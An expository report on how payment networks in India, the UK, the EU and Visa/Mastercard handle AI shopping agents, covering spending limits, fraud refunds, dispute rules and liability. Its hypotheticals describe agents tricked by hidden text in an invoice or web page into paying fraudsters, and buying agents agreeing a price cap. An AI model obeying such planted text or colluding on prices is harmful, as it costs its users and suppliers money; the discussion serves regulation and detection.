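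Restricting payments to merchants may prevent more fraud than limiting their amounts, because a criminal who wants an agent's money has to get a merchant account, which normally involves more checks than a personal one. The lower limit on the first day helps someone who has been tricked into linking the wrong software, provided they notice within a day. The rule that the two devices must be physically close during linking makes sense for a watch or a car but is hard to apply to software in a data centre.

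### Reserve Pay: setting money aside

The other product, Reserve Pay, limits the agent to money the customer has already set aside. *UPI Reserve Pay*, a guide for merchants from the payment company Razorpay, gives the example of a customer who reserves ₹2,000 a month for groceries. The customer enters a PIN once, and the bank blocks that amount in their account. As the grocer fills each order, it collects the exact price from the blocked money without another PIN. The customer can block up to ₹10,000 (the $105 that Reuters reported) for up to 90 days.

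Once the customer has approved the block, Reserve Pay works much like a card. The merchant's side requests each payment, and the bank releases it if enough money remains in the block. The bank doesn't need to know whether a person or an agent placed the order. According to *UPI Reserve Pay (SBMD) FAQs* from Pine Labs, another payment company, banks currently allow only one block per customer. An agent that orders 40 bags of rice can therefore waste at most ₹10,000 before the customer has to enter a PIN again. So far, the system is open only to certain kinds of merchants, including grocers, pharmacies and taxi firms.

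Reserve Pay protects customers less well when they want to stop the agent. India's rules for recurring payments usually require notice 24 hours before the money moves, but Pine Labs says that Reserve Pay payments need no advance notice. It also says that customers can't cancel a block on their funds in their UPI app and must ask the merchant to do it. Until the merchant agrees or the block expires, the customer can't use the remaining money, even during a dispute with that merchant.

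Razorpay (2025) promised "instant revocation" when it announced a pilot that used both Reserve Pay and UPI Circle. The two companies may be describing different features, since UPI Circle does let account holders unlink software. But the difference matters to a customer whose agent starts to misbehave.

### The ChatGPT pilot and a private protocol

Razorpay announced that pilot with NPCI and OpenAI on 9 October 2025, the day after NPCI opened UPI Circle to software. A ChatGPT user could ask for the ingredients for a Thai vegetable curry for four. The agent would search the catalogue of BigBasket, an online grocer, show the options and place the order after the user confirmed once. Axis Bank and Airtel Payments Bank were the banking partners.

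Because the user confirmed each order, the pilot mainly tested whether people could pay without leaving the chat. Razorpay described payments that an agent completes by itself as something to explore later. The announcement came at the start of the pilot, so it has no figures on mistaken orders, refunds or disputes.

In June 2026, Pine Labs, a private company, launched a protocol called P3P, which lets an agent make UPI payments after the customer "authorises once, upfront", according to *Pine Labs Launches AI Agentic Payment Protocol for Frictionless UPI Transactions* (2026). The first service to use it was Gullak, whose customers can tell an agent to buy digital gold at a target price. Gold is an easy case for a signed instruction because software can compare the current price with the target, and grams of gold are interchangeable.

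### Why NPCI put its own protocol on hold

NPCI was meanwhile developing a common standard for the whole network, the Unified Agent Protocol (called the Unified Agentic Protocol in some reports). Deccan Chronicle's *India Preparing Framework to Let AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments* (2026), a Reuters report from 1 September, said the protocol would allow small payments without approval for each one.

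India's plan for agent payments on UPI combined most of the controls that card companies have introduced separately. *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network* (Apetrei, 2026) describes a system built on UPI Circle and Reserve Pay, in which customers set rules for when and how much an agent may pay. The system would also have spending limits, identity checks and a record for auditors. Agents would probably buy groceries first, and later make purchases triggered by discounts or investment prices. NPCI also planned a framework for deciding who bears a loss, but Reuters's sources gave no details.

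NPCI intended to launch the protocol at a conference in Mumbai on 10 September. Late the evening before, it told payment companies that the launch was off, according to Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026). Five people familiar with the decision told the newspaper that NPCI was waiting for clearance from the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank. Two of them expected NPCI to spend the next few months addressing the concerns before applying again.

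Those concerns included how to protect users, who might be liable when an agent goes "rogue", and how to govern a technology that keeps changing. One of the five said that existing guidelines are written for human users and that India needs enforceable guidelines for agents. NPCI didn't respond to the newspaper's questions, so it isn't clear which problem mattered most to the central bank.

The hold shows one advantage of a central rail, since a single regulator could stop a launch that might have reached hundreds of banks. That would be much harder with agents that type card numbers into web forms. But existing agent payments may have continued. Business Standard listed P3P as already in use and mentioned no order to suspend it. Delaying the common standard may therefore have left private systems running without a shared register of agents or rule on losses.

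Since then, the discussion in India has centred on responsibility. Business Standard's *BFSI Summit* (2026) reports that at a conference in October, Nirav Kamdar, Amazon Pay's chief technology officer, proposed a way to divide losses. The customer could bear the loss if they failed to state a condition. If the agent broke a stated condition, the regulated company responsible for the agent could bear it. The shopper in the earlier examples would then get a refund for the $162 shoes but not for the road shoes. An AI company without a payments licence might still avoid the loss, unless its regulated partner recovered the money from it by contract.

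On 23 November, the RBI published draft rules that would let bank customers name a trusted adult to approve transfers above an amount the customer chooses. The bank would cancel any such transfer not approved within an hour. This could be a useful check on an agent with access to a bank account. However, Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026) notes that the draft excludes UPI, merchant payments and recurring payments, the payments agents are most likely to make. The RBI also dropped an earlier proposal for a compulsory one-hour wait.

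In a speech that the RBI published on 7 December, deputy governor Swaminathan J. asked how a bank's monitoring could distinguish a payment the customer wanted from one that an agent made with the customer's genuine credentials but against their intentions. Prokerala's *Protect customers in era of agentic AI, RBI Dy Governor urges banks* (2026) reports that Swaminathan also wants customers to have effective ways to monitor, restrict and revoke an agent's authority. When the speech was published, there was still no public sign that the RBI had cleared NPCI's protocol.

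### The UK's refund rule

India's controls mostly limit what an agent can spend. The UK has focused on refunds, after years of criminals persuading people to send them money through Faster Payments, the country's instant payment system. Banks call this authorised push payment fraud, because the customer consents to the payment but a criminal has lied about who will receive it or what it is for.

Since 7 October 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator has required banks and other payment firms to refund most victims. The rule covers consumers, charities and very small businesses, for payments between UK accounts. The main terms are:

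- The customer can recover up to £85,000 per claim.
- The customer's bank may deduct an excess of up to £100.
- The bank must normally pay within five business days, although it can pause the clock to investigate.
- The customer has 13 months from the last payment to make a claim.
- The recipient's bank reimburses the sender's bank for half of the refund.

If a customer loses £900 to a fake landlord, the sending bank might refund £800 and then collect £400 from the bank that held the fraudster's account. The transfer itself remains final, so the banks fund the refund themselves unless they can recover some of the money. Splitting the cost gives the recipient's bank a reason to look for criminals among its own customers, which the sending bank can't do because it has never dealt with the fraudster.

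A bank can refuse to reimburse a customer who took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a specific warning without good reason. The negligence exception and the £100 excess don't apply to a customer whose vulnerability made them less able to protect themselves. The rule also excludes ordinary disputes with a genuine business, so someone who paid an honest builder for bad work has to use other remedies.

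Official figures suggest the rule has returned more money to victims. According to the regulator, banks refunded 88% of the money lost in eligible cases in the rule's first nine months, or about £112 million. In 2023, when refunds depended largely on a voluntary code, they refunded 67% of losses. The two percentages aren't fully comparable, since the newer one excludes cases the rule doesn't cover, such as transfers abroad.

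Refunding losses is different from preventing them. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reported that losses to this kind of fraud rose by about 12% to roughly £257 million in the first half of 2025, compared with the same period of 2024. Losses might have risen further without the rule, and a few large investment scams can change the total considerably.

The UK also has checks that apply before the money leaves. When a customer enters a new recipient, most banks compare the name with the one on the account. Since late October 2024, a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud has also been able to delay a payment by up to 72 hours longer than the law previously allowed. Both measures could help when an agent has been deceived. Ordinary software can act on a mismatched name, provided someone has programmed it to stop instead of continuing with the task.

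### Would the rule cover a deceived agent?

Take the small business in RUSI's example, whose agent reads an invoice with hidden text and sends £900 to a fraudster. There are three possible outcomes:

- The business didn't consent to this payment. The payment is unauthorised in the legal sense, and the business's bank should refund all or nearly all of the £900.
- The business consented, and the reimbursement rule covers tricks played on its software. The business gets at least £800, and the two banks share the cost.
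- The business consented, but the rule covers only tricks played on people. Neither bank owes anything.

The last outcome is a real possibility because the regulator's definition describes a criminal who manipulates, deceives or persuades a consumer into transferring money. Nobody at the business read the invoice, so a bank could argue that only the agent was deceived, and that software isn't a consumer.

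The business could reasonably reply that it uses the agent to read invoices, so lying to the agent is a way of lying to the business. The payment also went to someone the business never meant to pay, which is part of the same definition. The 2023 Act that led to the rule refers more broadly to payments made after fraud or dishonesty, with no stated requirement that a person believed the lie. If the definition excludes agents, the regulator could therefore probably amend it without a new Act of Parliament.

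The negligence exception would still cause disputes. Banks often show a warning before an unusual payment, and an agent might click through it as a routine step. The bank could then say that the customer ignored the warning, and the customer could reply that they never saw it. A refund rule for agents would need to specify whether a warning has to reach a person. If the rule required this, the agent would have to wait for its user whenever the bank was suspicious. That delay seems reasonable for a £900 payment to an unfamiliar account.

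The rule does not cover an agent's honest mistake, however clear the definition becomes. There is no fraud if no one lied and the agent ordered the wrong shoes.

### Card-style disputes for bank payments

Visa has designed a service that addresses some of the problems the UK's fraud rule does not cover. In September 2024, it announced Visa A2A (short for "account to account") for payments from British bank accounts. Visa planned to begin with household bills, then add subscriptions and eventually online shopping.

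The service relies on a permission called a variable recurring payment. In a banking app, the customer allows a business to collect varying amounts, up to a maximum for each payment and each period. A customer might let an energy company take up to £150 at a time and £300 a quarter. The bank enforces these limits, so they would hold even if an agent managed the customer's account with the energy company.

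Visa adds a rulebook and a dispute process, with protections it compares to those on cards. If a gym kept charging a customer who had cancelled, the customer could raise the problem in their banking app. The original transfer would still be final, but the merchant's side can send the refund as a new payment, and the companies that join the scheme agree by contract to follow its decisions. Something like a chargeback is therefore possible even when payments are final, as long as the recipient has agreed to the rules in advance.

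That condition also limits the protection. A fraudster with an ordinary bank account hasn't joined Visa's scheme, and an agent that pays by plain bank transfer gets none of the scheme's dispute rights. Visa also didn't design the service for agents that shop around. A customer normally gives permission to one business at a time, so they would have to approve each new shop the agent found.

Disputes over an agent's choices would be as awkward as they are with card payments, because a gym does nothing wrong when it enrolls a customer in an annual plan that their agent picked by mistake.

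### Which design suits an agent?

| What goes wrong | Small reserved balance | Shared bank liability | Dispute rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays a fraudster | The customer loses at most the balance | The banks refund most of the loss, if the rule covers deceived agents | A refund is possible only if the fraudster's business joined the scheme |
| An honest shop fails to deliver | The customer must ask the shop for a refund | The fraud rule doesn't apply | The customer can probably recover the money |
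| The agent orders the wrong item | The customer loses at most the balance, unless the shop takes it back | The fraud rule doesn't apply | The customer probably gets nothing, because the shop kept to the order |

Of the three, only a small reserved balance limits losses from every cause, because nobody has to decide whether the agent was deceived, careless or misunderstood. It also needs no cooperation from the recipient. But the customer loses whatever the agent wastes, and can't use the agent for anything expensive. A ₹10,000 balance would cover a few weeks of groceries but not most international flights.

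Shared liability works best for large payments. Reserve Pay's maximum is worth less than £100, so a British bank that applied the full excess could refund none of it. For a £5,000 fraud, the excess hardly matters, and the refund could save a small business from serious trouble. Banks would need to fund these refunds, though. Card issuers can do so partly from the fees on each purchase, but British banks generally don't charge consumers for Faster Payments. If banks also had to refund customers whose agents were deceived, some might prefer to keep agents out of their customers' accounts.

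Dispute rights are useful when the agent buys from established businesses, and they are the only design here that gives a shop a direct reason to deliver what it sold. But they require merchants to join and probably to pay for membership, which makes a cheap bank transfer less appealing.

A rail could combine the three according to the size and purpose of the payment. The agent might buy groceries from a reserved balance without asking, pay larger bills only to businesses that accept disputes, and need its user's approval for any large transfer to a new account. A rule like the UK's could then cover fraud that got past the approval. UPI already has the reserved balance and can require a PIN, so it mainly lacks a settled rule on refunds.

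None of the three designs makes the agent provider bear the loss. Reserve Pay leaves it with the customer, the UK rule divides it between two banks, and Visa's dispute process recovers it from the merchant's side. Of the proposals for bank payments, Kamdar's comes closest to making the provider of a faulty agent pay, but no payment network has adopted it yet.

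## What can a payment network see, and whom can it punish?

A payment network could cut off an agent provider whose agents keep making mistakes, even if no rule makes providers pay for them. It would need power over the provider and data that reveal the mistakes. Card networks have both when a shop cheats its customers, but they see less of what an agent does, and their powers over agent providers are newer and less clearly defined.

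### What an approval request contains

When an agent buys running shoes for $120, the shop's acquirer sends an authorisation request, which asks the issuer to approve the payment. A sample request in Paymentology's *Authorization samples* contains the date and time, the type of purchase, the amount, and the shop's name and address. Requests normally also include the card number or token, numbers that identify the shop and its acquirer, and a four-digit category code, such as 5661 for shoe shops.

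The request asking a card issuer to approve a payment usually doesn't list the items. A $120 payment to a sports shop could be for trail shoes, road shoes or a small tent. Shops sometimes send itemised data for purchases on business cards, but generally after the issuer has approved the payment. The request also leaves out the user's instruction to the agent and the agent's reasons for its choice.

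Visa has started to reward shops that send more data. According to AlgeriaTech, a technology news site, shops in the United States and Canada can earn a fee reduction of 0.05% by including the buyer's device ID, internet address, email and billing address. That saves the shop six cents on the shoes. These details might expose an agent that hasn't identified itself, for example if hundreds of customers seem to share one server, but they don't show what it bought.

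### What Visa's agent products add

Visa learns more when a registered agent pays. A recorded instruction has fields for a description, an amount above which to decline the payment, an expiry time and data about the device, according to a Visa technical guide. After paying, the agent reports the outcome, including order details and product information, according to software documentation from CyberSource, a payments company that Visa owns. The system's reply only acknowledges receipt of the report. An agent that mistook road shoes for trail shoes could report that it had bought trail shoes.

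| Information | Ordinary online card payment | Payment through Visa's agent programme |
|---|---|---|
| Amount, time, shop and category | Yes | Yes |
| Company that requested the token | Only if the payment uses a token | Yes |
| User's instruction | No | As the agent provider recorded it |
| Item bought | Usually not | As the agent reports it afterwards |
| Why the agent chose the item | No | Not in the records Visa is known to require |

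In June 2026, Visa announced Agent Score, which lets merchants test whether AI agents can find their way around a website and complete a purchase there. It doesn't rate the agents themselves. The closest thing to a score for an agent is Visa's new signal of how far to trust a token, which depends partly on how the token has been used. That signal covers only one token on one user's card, so Visa would have to combine the results for all of a provider's tokens to judge that provider.

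Visa also announced a Large Transaction Model, an AI model trained on billions of payments. Visa says it detects more fraud while wrongly declining fewer purchases, but the announcement gave no error rates or separate results for agents. *Why Trust is the Ultimate Currency in Agentic Commerce* (Lobo, 2025) makes another company claim, that Visa analyses 500 data elements in every transaction. Many of these presumably come from the card's history rather than the approval request. A model that compares purchases with a customer's habits may detect a thief quickly, but if the customer's own agent bought the wrong shoes from a familiar shop, the purchase would look normal.

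### How a network punishes a shop

Visa usually has no direct contract with a shop, so it puts pressure on the shop's acquirer. Visa can charge the acquirer fees, require it to fix the problem or restrict its business. The acquirer can then bill the shop, hold back some of its takings or stop serving it. *Introducing VAMP*, a guide from Visa's subsidiary Verifi, explains that the acquirer is accountable when a merchant in its portfolio takes excessive risks.

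The guide describes the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program. Each month, Visa calculates a ratio for payments in which the shop doesn't handle the card, such as online purchases. A fact sheet from Visa (2025) gives the formula:

**ratio = (fraud reports + disputes) ÷ settled payments**

| Who exceeds the threshold | Level | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Acquirer | Above standard | 0.5% or more, but less than 0.7% |
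| Acquirer | Excessive | 0.7% or more |
| Merchant | Excessive | 1.5% or more |

These thresholds apply in the United States, Canada, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, and only in months with at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes. The merchant threshold in these regions was 2.2% until 1 April 2026. Visa applies the merchant threshold only if the acquirer's own ratio is below 0.5%. The acquirers' "registered Agents" mentioned in the fact sheet are contractors that work for banks, not AI agents.

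Suppose an online shoe shop settles 100,000 Visa payments in a month. Issuers report 800 of them as fraud and also dispute 500 of those 800. Customers dispute another 300 payments because of problems with the goods. The ratio is:

**(800 + 500 + 300) ÷ 100,000 = 1.6%**

The shop exceeds both the 1.5% threshold and the minimum of 1,500 cases. Only 1,100 payments went wrong, but 500 of them count twice, once as a fraud report and once as a dispute.

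*Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*, a support page from the processor Checkout.com, lists a fee of $8 per case, which comes to $12,800 for this shop that month. The first breach in 12 months gets a grace period. According to TabaPay's *The Next Phase of Visa's VAMP initiative*, Visa charges the acquirer, which may pass the fee on to the shop.

Suppose 150 of the disputes about goods came from customers whose agents had ordered the wrong size. Without them, the shop would have had 1,450 cases and a ratio of 1.45%, below both limits. The shop sent exactly what the agents ordered, but it could face a fee because of another company's software, since the formula doesn't take the agent provider into account.

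Winning the disputes wouldn't lower the ratio, according to Redo's *Visa VAMP thresholds for 2026, and what they mean for Shopify merchants* (2026). The shop could instead offer refunds early, because Visa doesn't count disputes that companies resolve in time through its pre-dispute services. A shop might reasonably refund a $40 purchase that it could have defended, and it might also start turning agents away.

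Acquirers have their own reasons to act before a shop counts as excessive. An acquirer with 60,000 cases in 10 million payments has a ratio of 0.6%. At the fee of $4 per case that Checkout.com gives for this level, it would owe $240,000 for the month. It may therefore put pressure on a shop with a ratio of 1%, well below the merchant threshold. A small shop with 200 cases in 5,000 payments has a ratio of 4% but too few cases to count as excessive by itself. Its acquirer still has reason to intervene, because those cases raise the acquirer's ratio.

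### The list of terminated merchants

A shop that loses its acquirer could apply to another, so acquirers share lists of merchants they have dropped for serious reasons. The best-known is Mastercard's MATCH (Mastercard Alert to Control High-risk Merchants). Reasons for listing a merchant include excessive chargebacks, fraud, money laundering and breaches of the network's standards.

An acquirer must check the list before it accepts a new merchant. It may still accept a listed merchant, but many acquirers refuse or demand stricter terms. Entries normally last five years and include the main owners' names, so an owner can't easily start again under a new company name.

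The list makes it much harder to escape a penalty by changing banks. No public equivalent exists for agent providers. The Straits Times reports that each network will keep its own risk controls even under the planned know-your-agent framework. A provider that Visa removed could therefore continue with Mastercard, at least until Mastercard made its own decision.

### How sanctions could reach an AI company

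Registering agent providers gives Visa someone to hold responsible. When an agent enabler signs up a smaller provider, Visa requires the provider's legal name, website, location and contact email, plus either a tax or business number or details of its acquirer. Before handling real payments, a provider or enabler that connects to Visa directly must get Visa's approval to move from the sandbox to certification, and again to move to production.

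Visa could later apply pressure in several ways:

- **Remove the agent's key from the directory.** Shops that check signatures would stop recognising the agent, once any stored copies of the key had expired.
- **Withdraw its tokens.** The agent could no longer pay with them, but users could keep using their ordinary cards.
- **End its access.** The developer terms let Visa suspend or terminate a developer account at any time "in its sole discretion".

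Withdrawing tokens is a precise way to stop an agent because nobody has to cancel a card. It is less precise when an enabler requests tokens for several providers, since removing the enabler's number would stop them all. But the enabler must identify the provider each time it contacts Visa's system, so Visa may be able to block just one if the enabler identifies it correctly.

If an agent types the user's ordinary card number into a shop's web form, Visa has no token to withdraw. The issuer could block the card, but this would also stop the user's own purchases. Someone running a free model at home may have no account with Visa.

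Many agent providers are also merchants, because they sell subscriptions by card. Visa could in principle pressure them through their acquirers. But the monitoring ratio for a provider's own sales would include complaints about its subscription fees, not about purchases its agents made from other merchants. A provider could therefore have a low ratio even if its agents caused problems for thousands of other merchants.

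### No published failure rate for agents

The monitoring fact sheet, the onboarding guide and the published accounts of Visa's agent rules don't give a failure rate at which Visa suspends a provider. Visa doesn't publish its whole rulebook, so a private threshold may exist. Mastercard's public rules don't set a rate either, and in April FBT Gibbons found no mention of agents in them.

Visa could calculate a rate for each registered provider by dividing the fraud reports and disputes linked to its tokens by its settled payments. Choosing a threshold would be harder. In the earlier flight example, agents booked 1,000 travellers on unworkable connections, but only 100 disputed the charge. If those 1,000 bookings were among 20,000 made by one provider's agents, the dispute rate would be 0.5%, a third of the merchant threshold, even though 5% of the bookings were bad.

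A fixed threshold could also be unfair. Flights are harder to choose than milk, and a customer is more likely to dispute a useless $480 ticket than the wrong carton. Agents that book travel might therefore have a higher dispute rate than agents that buy groceries, even if they were better at their job. Visa could compare providers that do similar work and count returns as well as disputes. Auditors could check a sample of purchases against the users' requests.

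Leaving the decision to Visa's judgement lets it act before complaints arrive, for instance when a provider's signing key leaks. A published threshold might also encourage a provider to stay just below it. But Visa makes money from agent payments and has a partnership with OpenAI, so it has a commercial reason to be patient with a large provider. A published threshold would make favouritism easier to spot, and small providers would know what they had to do to stay in the programme.

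### Harms that involve many agents

Many agents acting at once can cause harm even when each payment looks normal. Mastercard (2026) expects activity involving many agents to grow. When it launched a product for payments between machines, it described agents that could trade with each other continuously and at high speed, in chains of transactions.

Suppose 40 companies use agents to buy office chairs that normally cost $100. The agents agree by message not to pay more than $80, so suppliers receive $200,000 less for 10,000 chairs. Competition law generally forbids competing buyers from fixing prices this way. Yet every payment is within its limit, the chairs arrive and nobody files a dispute.

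The network might notice that payments to these suppliers had fallen. But a sale, a cheaper chair or a new competitor could have the same effect, and the network usually can't tell how many chairs each payment covers. Much of the best evidence never enters the payment system. If a supplier offers a chair for $90 and an agent refuses, the network has no payment to record. An investigator would need the suppliers' quotes and the messages between the agents.

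A network would have a better chance of noticing many copies of one model making the same mistake. Suppose hidden text on a shop's website persuades 20,000 agents to buy a worthless $45 gadget within ten minutes. Together they spend $900,000, though none exceeds its user's $50 limit. If the shop usually receives 20 payments an hour and almost all the new payments use tokens from one provider, the network could detect the surge without knowing what the shop sells. It could then pause those tokens and contact the provider. But a popular product launch can look similar, so the network would sometimes interrupt honest sales.

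The same number of mistakes would be much harder to find if the agents ordered the wrong shoe size from 5,000 different shops. Each shop would receive only four bad orders, and any disputes would arrive weeks later under several reason codes. Visa could still group the disputes by provider if the agents used its tokens. But if three providers had built their agents on the same model, the errors would appear under three providers' names, because neither the signature nor the token identifies the model.

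Shared errors also make average failure rates less informative. If agents make a million purchases a month, each with a 0.1% chance of going wrong, independent errors will number about 1,000 in a typical month and rarely more than 1,100. If all the agents instead fail together, 999 months in 1,000 will have no errors, on average, and one will have a million. The long-run average is the same, but a monthly ratio would give no warning before the month when every purchase goes wrong.

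| Pattern | Could the network detect it? |
|---|---|
| Thousands of agents suddenly pay one shop | Probably, within minutes |
| Money circulates among a group of linked accounts | Often, if enough of the payments use the same network |
| One provider's agents make scattered mistakes | Only later, from disputes grouped by provider |
| Several providers' agents share a model's mistake | Unlikely without information about the model |
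| Buying agents agree a maximum price | Very unlikely from payment data alone |

Networks and banks already look for suspicious groups of accounts. Visa is developing a tool called Graph IQ, which it says will help banks uncover fraud networks and "money mules", people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. Such a tool tracks money between accounts. It could help find a ring of fake shops that had deceived many agents, but it isn't designed to find an agreement among honest customers' agents to underpay a genuine supplier.

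### How much should the network know?

A network that received the item details, instructions and agent logs for every purchase would detect more of these problems, but it would also learn a great deal about its cardholders. A $14 payment to a pharmacy reveals little, but an instruction to "buy a pregnancy test and send it to my office" reveals something the user may not have told anyone. A thief, an employer or a government might want those records.

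Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, says in The Shortcut's *Visa is testing AI agents that automatically shop for you* that the company doesn't share raw user data and that users decide which providers can see insights about their preferences. This promise doesn't limit how much data Visa collects. The data also have commercial value, since Visa offers agents "personalization signals" based on a consenting user's past purchases. If Visa collected itemised records to oversee agents, users would need an enforceable rule against using those records for marketing.

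The operator of India's proposed Unified Agent Protocol would check only that a payment request was genuine and would not see what the agent was buying, according to Outlook Business' *India Plans AI-Powered UPI Payments Framework Through Unified Agent Protocol*.

The protocol's identity checks and spending limits could still stop an unregistered agent or an oversized payment. The operator could also detect the surge of $45 payments from the amount, time and recipient of each one. It couldn't tell that an agent had bought the wrong shoes, but even with a list of items, it would need to know what the user had asked for. The operator would mainly lose the ability to investigate patterns such as the price agreement, because it couldn't compare what different buyers had paid for the same chair.

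As a compromise, the shop and the agent provider could keep the sensitive records and give the network only a hash of them. If a user disputed a payment, the companies would release the records for that purchase, and the hash would show whether anyone had changed them. In the office chair example, a competition authority could use its legal powers to demand the agents' messages and the suppliers' quotes. But it would first need a reason to suspect an agreement, and that might have to come from a supplier who noticed that 40 customers had all refused to pay more than $80.

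## Have payment rules changed behaviour before?

A network that can't detect an agent's mistakes might still reduce them by making the right company pay for them, which would give that company a reason to look for them. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi set out the economic argument for this approach in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He aimed to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them, rather than to prevent every accident. That often means putting the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent it for the least money.

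### The argument and where it fails

Applied to agents, the argument has these premises:

1. Someone can prevent the loss for less than the loss itself costs.
2. Whoever writes the rule can tell who that is.
3. Under the rule, that party actually bears the loss.
4. That party notices its losses and knows how to prevent more of them.
5. It therefore spends money on prevention, because paying for the losses would cost more.

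Suppose one provider's agents keep misreading discounts, and the mistakes cost 1,000 shops a total of $100,000 a year. The provider could fix the software for $20,000. Each shop could instead run its own check for $500 a year, or $500,000 in total. If the shops bear the loss, each loses about $100 a year and has no reason to spend $500. If the provider bears it, the fix pays for itself within months. The shops could pool their money and pay the provider to fix its software, but 1,000 shops would struggle to organise that, so the rule on who bears the loss affects whether the software gets fixed.

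The argument fails if the provider can't pay. A developer with $10,000 in the bank can't lose more than that, however much damage its agents do, so a $20,000 fix looks like a bad deal. The argument also fails if the party bearing the loss can't see the risk, as when a shop doesn't know an agent filled in its order form.

A provider could also pass the cost on through terms of service that make users cover the losses. Passing it on through higher subscription prices is less of a problem, because a rival whose agents make fewer mistakes could charge less. Users can also prevent some losses by giving clear instructions, but they may take less care with them if someone else always pays.

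### The American chip-card deadline

The magnetic stripe on a payment card holds the same data for every payment, so a criminal who copies it can make a working counterfeit. A chip generates a new code for each payment. Many countries moved to chips in the 2000s, often because of a government initiative, but the United States waited. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018), in *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*, explain that the card networks then changed who paid for fraud instead of ordering anyone to adopt chips.

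Issuers had generally paid for fraud in shops. From 1 October 2015, the loss from a counterfeit card depended on who had adopted the new technology:

| | Shop has no chip terminal | Shop has a chip terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer hasn't supplied a chip card | Issuer pays | Issuer pays |
| Issuer has supplied a chip card | Shop pays | Issuer pays |

Card issuers and shops both changed their equipment. According to the Kansas City Fed, part of the US central bank, the share of in-person credit and debit payments made with a chip card at a chip terminal rose from less than 5% in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022. There was no similar group of American shops without a deadline, so nobody can say exactly how much of the increase the rule caused. Some shops would have bought chip terminals anyway when their old ones wore out.

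The rule shifted fraud losses to merchants. Hayashi and colleagues compared payment processors' data for a year before the deadline and the year after it. Merchants' losses from fraud on in-person payments without a PIN rose sixfold as a share of sales. Total fraud on magnetic-stripe payments didn't rise over the period, so most of the increase came from the rule. After the deadline, merchants lost more than $900 to fraud per $1 million of magnetic-stripe sales, but only about $2 per $1 million of chip sales.

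That gave a large retailer a strong reason to change. A café with $50,000 of stripe sales a year would have lost about $45 at the same rate, probably less than the price of a terminal. Some small and medium-sized shops bought terminals but still had to pay for fraud while they waited for the certification needed to read chips. Processors may have served large merchants first. Visa responded in July 2016 by stopping chargebacks for counterfeit fraud below $25. From that October, it also made the issuer cover any counterfeit payments after the first ten on an account.

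### What happened to the fraud

The results for counterfeit fraud were mixed. Fumiko Hayashi of the Kansas City Fed calculated counterfeit fraud rates for debit cards on networks that have traditionally checked a PIN and on those that relied on a signature, such as Visa and Mastercard.

| Counterfeit fraud per $10,000 of in-person debit payments | 2015 | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks that traditionally use a PIN | $3.20 | $4.40 | $1.70 |
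| Visa, Mastercard and Discover | $9.00 | $6.60 | $9.10 |

In France and Australia, the 2021 figure was about 10 cents. One likely reason for the American result is that criminals kept using the stripe. They copied card data with devices hidden in cash machines and fuel pumps, then made counterfeit cards with deliberately damaged chips. When a terminal couldn't read the chip, it sometimes read the stripe instead. Fraud with lost or stolen debit cards nearly tripled on the Visa-type networks, from $1.60 to $4.50 per $10,000. A chip doesn't stop a thief who has the real card, and these networks didn't require a PIN.

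The figures are estimates for large issuers. Hayashi had to assume that these issuers had the same split between in-person and online payments as the whole industry.

Some fraud also moved online. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) reports the results of a Federal Reserve survey of the card networks. In-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. The overall fraud rate hardly changed.

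Growth in online shopping explains only part of that rise. Based on the survey's figures, remote payments grew by about 11% in value, which would have added roughly $0.4 billion of fraud at the 2015 rate. The remaining $0.8 billion is close to the amount by which in-person fraud fell. Criminals may have moved online, though the match could be a coincidence.

The shift looks smaller for debit cards. Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States After the Migration to Chip*, found that online fraud on Visa-type networks was already rising before the deadline, from $14.30 per $10,000 in 2013 to $16.90 in 2015. It rose by less than $2 over the next two years, whereas many other countries had seen a surge after they adopted chips. Hayashi suggests that American criminals had less reason to move online because in-person fraud was still fairly easy, and that American companies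 already had better online defences. The two studies may differ partly because of credit cards, whose overall fraud rate rose in 2016 while the rate for debit cards fell.

Over a longer period, debit card fraud more than doubled. The Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*, a report on large issuers, puts losses at $7.80 per $10,000 of payments in 2011 and $17.60 in 2023. Multiplying these by each party's share gives:

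| Loss per $10,000 of debit payments | 2011 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Merchants | $2.99 | $8.78 |
| Issuers | $4.66 | $4.98 |
| Cardholders | Less than 15 cents | $3.84 |

Issuers, which decide whether to approve each payment, bore almost the same loss as before. Merchants' losses rose largely because online shopping grew, and merchants usually pay for online fraud. The increase for cardholders is harder to explain, because Hayashi found no change in consumer protection law or network rules between 2011 and 2021. Issuers may have become stricter about refunds, or cardholders may have become slower to report fraud. Much of the added loss fell on cardholders, who can do little to prevent fraud, even though the networks promise them zero liability.

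### Strong customer authentication in Europe

The EU combined a legal requirement with liability for losses. Since 2020, it has required payment providers to apply strong customer authentication, a check with two independent factors, unless an exemption applies. A provider that uses an exemption is liable if the payment turns out to be unauthorised in the legal sense, so it has a reason to use exemptions selectively.

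The newest official evidence is the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* from the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank. Its figures cover the European Economic Area except Liechtenstein, which leaves the EU, Norway and Iceland. In 2024, the fraud rate for card payments within the area was twice as high without strong authentication as with it. For payments to merchants' banks outside the area, the rate without it was three times as high by value and four times as high by number.

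These comparisons don't show how much fraud the requirement prevented. The report's data begin in 2022, so they include no period before the rule. Providers also tend to exempt payments that look safe, which should reduce fraud in the unauthenticated group. Criminals, however, seek out payments that skip the check. If they move from authenticated payments to exempt ones, the gap between the two groups widens without any fall in total fraud.

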